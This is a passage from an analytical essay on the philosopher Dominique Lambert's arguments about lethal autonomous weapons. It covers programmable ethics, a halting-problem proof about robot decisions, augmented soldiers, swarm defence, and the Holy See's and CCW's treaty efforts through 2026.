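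Average error rates would not be enough, because copies of a program share its faults, so many robots could make the same mistake at once. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022) identified three difficulties in making a machine follow the laws of war: the rules are of different kinds, their meaning varies, and applying them takes reasoning about the whole situation. Schieman thinks that whether engineers can overcome these difficulties is an empirical question. If they can, that greatly strengthens the case Müller and Simpson (2015) made in *Réguler les robots-tueurs, plutôt que les interdire* for regulating such weapons instead of banning them.

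Lambert objects to killings that no person decided on, so his argument from responsibility would hold even if robots clearly killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. But he would then have to say how many additional civilian deaths he would accept to uphold this principle, and he does not.

### Whether ethics can be programmed

Arkin's plan works only if engineers can write the laws of war into a program. Lambert suspects that utilitarianism is the only ethic a program can apply, because it turns moral choice into calculation. Someone must still decide how to measure the value of a life, how far ahead to count consequences, and how much risk to accept. His suspicion goes too far, because Arkin's governor works by prohibitions and does not need to add up well-being. But Lambert is right that every programmed ethic reflects somebody's choices, and that calling the result a "moral machine"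 can hide those choices.

His better argument is about interpretation. Judges and soldiers sometimes have to depart from a rule to preserve its purpose. In a passage that de Boisboissel quotes, Lambert accepted that a program can check whether certain rules are satisfied, but held that moral judgement also depends on the act, its context and the intention behind it. He added that there are no rules for when to leave the rules. If engineers write a rule for exceptions, a new case may require an exception to that rule too. This resembles Gödel's result that enlarging a formal system always leaves another unprovable sentence, but it is only an analogy. A machine might also learn to handle exceptions without a written rule, as people do. Language models already apply rules to unfamiliar cases in ordinary language, but only tests can show how reliably they would do so in combat.

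Lambert cites Englert and colleagues for a mathematical limit on what robots can decide. They considered several versions of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley. In the last version, a robot must decide whether to release a suspected saboteur who has delivered the software for a railway switch. It should release her only if the software will never send a trolley towards workers on the track. The robot has all the information it needs, because it can read the whole program, but Englert and colleagues proved that no robot can decide correctly for every possible program.

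The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose an algorithm A could always answer it. A programmer could then write a program P that takes any program's code, uses A to find out whether that program stops when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, P would stop exactly if it did not stop. This is impossible, so A cannot exist.

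For any program B, one can write switch software that runs B for as many steps as there are digits in the software's input, and sends the trolley towards the workers if B stops within those steps. This software is dangerous for some input if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could always recognise dangerous software could therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

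The theorem is sound but limited. It shows that the robot must fail in some cases, but Englert and colleagues leave open whether such cases are rare. They make no claim about people, so they do not show that a human guard would do better. A robot could also reject any software without a proof of safety, and Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply proofs that a computer can check. Above all, the robot's problem is about computer code. A soldier deciding whether someone is surrendering is short of time and information, and the halting problem has no bearing on either.

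Passamonti (2024) extends the argument to machines that infer moral principles from the bottom up, and concludes that they cannot reason morally as people do. That conclusion also requires the premise that human moral reasoning is not bound by the limits of computation, which the halting problem cannot establish. Englert and colleagues also foresaw that a government might misuse their theorem to excuse a robot's war crime as a provably unavoidable exception, and Lambert fears the same kind of excuse.

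### Invention by machines

Two mathematical results from 2026 bear on Lambert's claim that machines innovate only by prescribed rules. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. By July, work with the AI model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when systems of polynomials can be reversed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) judged it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the counterexample.

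Part of the claim is conceptual. A program produces everything by carrying out instructions, including instructions for changing its instructions. No discovery could refute this, so we cannot infer from it what machines will be unable to discover. "Prescribed" is also ambiguous. Engineers prescribed the arithmetic by which the models learn and run, but not the counterexample. Human brains may also follow rules in this weak sense, if their cells obey physical laws. Dubarle's appeal to a "creative energy" in the mind names the supposed difference without explaining it.

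The testable part of the argument is the claim that machines never truly invent and never step outside an existing framework. If invention means finding what experts missed for decades, the results of 2026 refute the claim that machines never invent. They are weaker evidence that machines can step outside an existing framework, because people had posed both problems. In other cases people also supplied the method. The AI-assisted searches that found record-breaking elliptic curves in 2026 used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. A clearer test would be whether a machine, without a person setting the problem, introduces a concept that mathematicians build a new field around.

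Lambert's case for a ban does not depend on how inventive machines can be. A weapon that can find what experts overlooked is harder to predict, so more inventive machines would strengthen his argument that such weapons are unpredictable.

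## Advising the United Nations, the Holy See and the French army

### The first expert meeting, May 2014

In November 2013, CCW member states agreed to hold four days of informal talks on autonomous weapons the following May. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014), 87 countries attended, a record for such a meeting. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, and she and her colleagues took detailed notes.

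Lambert spoke on the second morning, 14 May, in a session on ethics that he shared with Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. His talk was titled "The ethics of robotics and the human-machine interrelation", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts*. In Wareham's summary, he called robots "vital" for relieving people of dirty, dangerous or boring jobs, but said that autonomous weapons raise deep questions about the value of human life. He wanted clear criteria for armed robots and a human in the loop whenever they are used.

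Taken literally, this last demand is stricter than the strong supervision he set as a minimum in 2017, which requires only a human on the loop. But Wareham's summary is only two sentences long, and people often use "in the loop" loosely, so we cannot be sure that he changed his mind.

The delegates responded to Lambert and Asaro together. Canada suggested that the "ugh factor" differs between societies and may fade as civilian robots become common. Germany agreed that new technologies change what people accept, but did not want society to get used to weapons making life-and-death decisions before it had thought this through. Pakistan and Japan worried that such weapons would make it easier to go to war. The United States replied that weapons are tools and that people remain responsible for deploying them, and asked how the ethics would change if autonomy reduced civilian casualties.

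Canada's point is a good objection to arguments that rely on disgust, but it does little to weaken Lambert's. His main concern is who is responsible for a killing, and people can get used to a weapon without resolving that question.

That afternoon three lawyers told the delegates that autonomous weapons are not inherently illegal. One of them, Matthew Waxman of Columbia University, called a ban unnecessary and inappropriate. If they were right, opponents needed either new law or an ethical argument for making it. Only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan explicitly called for a ban during the meeting. Most of the other states that spoke stressed "meaningful human control", a phrase Asaro had also used. Wareham does not report that any delegation took up Lambert's criteria.

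### A professor in the Holy See's delegation

Lambert spoke in 2014 as a professor from Namur, but by 2019 he was part of the Holy See's delegation to the group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons, which met in March and August that year. The United Nations' *List of participants* (2019) names him as one of the delegation's four members. Descriptions of him as an expert for the Holy See rest mainly on this entry and on what he told Hayois about working with its mission. The entry does not record what he advised or whether anyone followed his advice.

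It is unclear from the mission's earlier papers, which de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi reprinted in their 2017 volume, how far back Lambert's advice goes. On 13 May 2014, the day before Lambert's talk, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi told the meeting that machines could not replace people in decisions over life and death, even if programmers could make them comply with the laws of war. In April 2015 the mission submitted a longer paper that is much closer to Lambert's writing. It defines a robot, as he does, by its sensors, its processors and its means of acting on its surroundings. It also uses "anthropological coherence" as a standard for judging technology and, like Lambert, draws on the philosopher Paul Ricœur's idea that a judge humanises the law.

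The shared definition proves little, because it is standard in robotics. The French roboticist Raja Chatila had given the 2014 meeting a similar list. The appeal to coherence is stronger evidence, since Lambert explained the same principle under his own name in a 2015 journal article. Still, the mission signed the paper, and diplomats and their advisers take ideas from each other. Lambert may have drafted the paper, commented on it or learned from it.

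The mission also used a different criterion from Lambert's. In 2015 it wanted to prohibit any lethal weapon that might escape effective human control, including weapons that are automatic but not autonomous. This wording could cover a munition that uses a trained neural network but no longer learns, which Lambert's focus on uncontrolled learning leaves out.

In April 2016 the mission set three conditions for significant human control. Someone must be able to switch off the autonomous mode at any time, and both the robot's possible behaviours and everything in its surroundings must be known. As a warning, it described an unarmed robot that reprograms itself while repairing a nuclear power station. The site is well marked out, but nobody can be sure what the robot will do there. Almost any weapon on a battlefield would fail the condition about surroundings, because nobody knows who might walk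 into the area.

### The 2017 volume

The Caritas in Veritate Foundation, based near Geneva, published *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* in November 2017. Its editors were Alice de La Rochefoucauld, who directed the foundation, and Stefano Saldi, who worked at the Holy See's mission. Lambert wrote all three essays in the first half: a long one on armed robots, a shorter one on augmented soldiers and a brief one that ends with a checklist. The second half reprints four Holy See documents from 2014 to 2016.

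Saldi wrote the editorial with Father Antoine Abi Ghanem, a colleague at the mission who had translated Lambert's first essay into English. They follow Lambert closely, often sentence by sentence. For instance, they repeat his statement that a machine is a set of circuits and can never be morally responsible.

De La Rochefoucauld's introduction to the documents contains the best evidence that Lambert influenced the Holy See. She wrote that the mission had worked with some states, the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots towards a treaty banning LAWS, "as defined in the first part of this publication", and Lambert wrote that part.

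But Lambert gives more than one definition there. He starts from the US Department of Defense's, which covers all LAWS, innovative or not. His firm ban applies only to innovative robots, so a treaty based on the American definition would prohibit many more weapons. De La Rochefoucauld also says that the mission had been making this effort "from the beginning", so a definition printed in 2017 can hardly have guided all of it.

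Lambert also drew on the views of church bodies. He argued against the European Parliament's idea of "electronic persons" by quoting the secretariat of the European Union's Catholic bishops, which had objected that "Freedom is more than autonomy."

### Ten questions about a weapon

Lambert proposed ten questions that he hoped countries with different philosophies might agree to ask, even though he did not expect them to agree on one ethical theory. The questions concern the predictability of the machine, the freedom of its users, their individuality, human dignity, bodily integrity, private life, the effects on civilians, the capacity for human relationships, the limits of algorithms, and responsibility.

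Suppose an army withdraws from a town after a ceasefire but keeps an armed drone circling above it. The drone's software is fixed. If the drone detects someone setting up a mortar, it fires after ten seconds unless an operator stops it.

On predictability, Lambert asks whether the robot's behaviour and area of action stay within the limits set by the responsible authorities. Engineers can keep the drone over the town fairly easily, but guaranteeing that it will never mistake a surveyor's tripod for a mortar is much harder.

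*Effects on civilians.* He asks whether the users are aware of the fear that such machines cause. He writes that people under constant watch may not dare to travel or gather, so the drone can harm them even if it never fires. He also argues that an army that leaves its robots behind has not really withdrawn.

Lambert asks whether we can clearly identify who is responsible. The operator had ten seconds, the commander approved the rule, and a company built the recognition software. The army could easily make responsibility clearer by naming the commander as responsible before the drone takes off.

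Lambert gives the questions no weights and sets no pass mark, so he leaves open what to do when the answers are mixed. Several questions begin "Are we aware", and an army can truthfully answer yes without changing anything. The questions would be most useful to designers, who might decide to leave this drone unarmed. They would need thresholds and an outside examiner to serve as a test of whether a weapon is lawful.

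### Augmented soldiers

Lambert applies the principle of anthropological consistency to soldiers as well as to their weapons. An army augments soldiers when it raises their performance with drugs, implants, genetic changes or machines. Armies on all sides of the Second World War already gave soldiers drugs to keep them awake. Other cases are speculative, such as tiny robots in the bloodstream that release stimulants into a whole regiment on command. In Lambert's most extreme example, a superior uses the robots to kill a captured soldier who is about to reveal secrets.

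He sets three main conditions: an augmentation should be reversible and respect the body, soldiers should be able to refuse it, and it must never reduce a person to a tool. He welcomes exoskeletons that help disabled people walk and pumps that regulate insulin. Such a pump puts chemicals into the body automatically, as do the robots in his example, but it serves the patient's health, while the robots let a commander control the soldier.

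Reversibility is the least convincing condition. Vaccines have lasting effects, and few people think that armies wrong their soldiers by vaccinating them. Lambert could say that a vaccine protects the body's normal functions. He does accept repairs that leave someone better off than before, such as a dental implant stronger than the tooth it replaces, and he separates repair from augmentation by referring to human nature. But that makes human nature the real test, and people who disagree about human nature will disagree about which cases count as repair. Lambert also gives a simpler reason for reversibility, which is that soldiers may later regret what the army did to them. This reason doesn't depend on a theory of human nature, and it applies far more to brain implants than to vaccines.

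The right to refuse is easier to defend, but it is hard to protect in an army because a soldier whose whole unit takes a drug may fear for his career or his comrades if he declines. Lambert allows that a pilot might take a stimulant once when the safety of an aircraft and its occupants depends on it, but he insists that military interests cannot outweigh a soldier's long-term health. To make refusal a real option, an army would have to ensure that soldiers who refuse are not punished and can transfer to other duties.

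He also argues that human weakness limits war. Soldiers who need sleep have to stop fighting, so drugs that abolish fatigue could make violence last longer. This may be true of whole campaigns, but exhausted soldiers also misread orders and shoot the wrong people. An army that wanted to limit violence and avoid these mistakes would keep operations short enough for the body to endure and send only rested soldiers. Lambert prefers "moral augmentation", by which he means better ethical training.

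### Saint-Cyr and defence against swarms

Lambert is also an associate researcher at the research centre of Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, where the French army trains its officers. In 2020 he and four co-authors published a book on the robotisation of armies, with a preface by a French general. One co-author, Pauline Warnotte, had attended the 2019 Geneva meetings as a legal adviser in Belgium's delegation. His most important paper for the centre, from March 2022, appeared on the French army's website with a note that it was not an official position.

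The paper is about attacks by large numbers of fast, connected machines that strike in several places at once. Lambert thinks people cannot perceive and decide nearly fast enough to counter such an attack, even with computers advising them. A simple calculation supports this view. If radar detects a hundred drones five kilometres away, flying towards the defenders at 50 metres per second, they have 100 seconds before the drones arrive, or one second for each drone.

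Lambert accepts purely defensive robots. Within set limits, they may choose among behaviours that nobody specifically ordered, as long as they strictly carry out the intentions of the authorities who deploy them. He calls this condition the permanent preservation of the meaning of actions. The link between commander and machine may be direct or consist of a carefully designed division of labour.

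Lambert warns that many interacting machines can produce collective behaviour that nobody expected, and that feedback can amplify small disturbances. For example, two automatic defences might each mistake the other's launches for an attack. If every launch provokes an average of 1.2 launches in reply, a single launch grows to about 9,000 after fifty exchanges. If the average is only 0.8, the exchange dies out. An army cannot establish this average by testing its own system, because the average also depends on the enemy's software. The exchange could run out of control even if every robot stayed within its permitted behaviours, so commanders would need to cap the total number of shots, the area and the time, as well as limit individual machines.

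Supporters of a complete ban can use this against him. Asaro argued in 2014 for meaningful human control over every use of violent force, and a defence that fires a hundred times in 100 seconds can hardly meet that standard unless one decision covers all the shots. They can add that "purely defensive" describes how an army uses a weapon. An army that can shoot down everything sent against it is also freer to attack. Lambert himself warned in 2017 that states might stockpile autonomous robots to deter swarm attacks and so start an arms race. He predicted that a ban on weapons presented in this way would be much harder to agree on.

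Those who argue from military necessity start from the same facts. At the 2014 meeting, the Czech Republic said it could accept a ban on machines that search for and destroy targets with no human in the loop, but not a ban on automatic defence against aircraft. Israel suggested limiting a system to particular territory, targets and tasks, and making it wait for a person when the situation was unclear. Lambert's position in 2022 was close to both. He and those who argue from military necessity disagree when limited defences are no longer enough. If an enemy's swarm learns during the battle, a commander will want defences that learn too, but Lambert rejects unsupervised learning because the machines might depart from their purpose.

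He describes the resulting dilemma as a choice between becoming barbaric and remaining passive. He mainly wants to prevent it from arising, through international procedures based on Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. He also suggests international cooperation to detect threats, perhaps modelled on the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. He admits that this model would need adapting. That would be difficult, because distant stations can detect the tremors from a nuclear explosion and any radioactive particles it releases, but a drone in autonomous mode can look exactly like one that a person is steering.

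Prevention also gives no guidance to a commander whose limited defences are failing. Lambert's principles imply that the commander must still not release machines that might escape control, even at the risk of losing. He comes close to saying so when he writes that a nation should not win a war by giving up its humanity. He also claims that uncontrollable weapons are not very effective in the long run, which would make the choice easier, but he offers little evidence for this. The exception he allows is easiest to justify when the targets are unmanned. His objection to killings that no person decided on then has much less force, because intercepting a drone kills nobody directly, though debris and missed shots can.

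### The Church's position and the treaty talks in 2026

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. They called autonomous weapons a cause for grave ethical concern and repeated Pope Francis's view that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In New York that May, the Holy See (2025) strongly supported a legally binding instrument to prohibit such weapons. In February 2026 its representative again called for a moratorium on developing and using them, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

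Lambert shares the aim, but he and the Holy See define the weapons to be banned slightly differently. In an earlier statement, the Holy See welcomed the UN Secretary-General's proposal for a treaty, by 2026, against weapons "that operate without human control or supervision". This wording seems to cover a munition with fixed software that searches for targets after its operators have lost contact with it, a case Lambert left uncertain. It might not cover a robot that retrains itself while an operator watches, ready to switch it off. Lambert would ban that robot because nobody controls what it learns.

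The Holy See's representative said in February 2026 that the burden of responsibility disappears when autonomous weapons become the combatants. Lambert holds that it stays with whoever gave the order, and that the machine only makes it easier to hide. His account is better, because it would be hard to prosecute a commander who was no longer responsible.

The Holy See did not get the treaty it wanted by 2026. The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva that November, and by its midpoint 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus, and its 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots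 agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep talking and no firm commitment.

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, emphasizes Russia's role more. It says an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections, and the new mandate asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and four other countries had wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

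A better definition of the weapons would probably not have changed this result, because the dispute was about whether any rules should be binding. Until that dispute is resolved, the main check is each state's legal review of its own new weapons, which Lambert wanted to strengthen in 2022. Article 36 binds only the parties to the 1977 protocol. The United States is not a party, but it reviews its weapons under its own rules.
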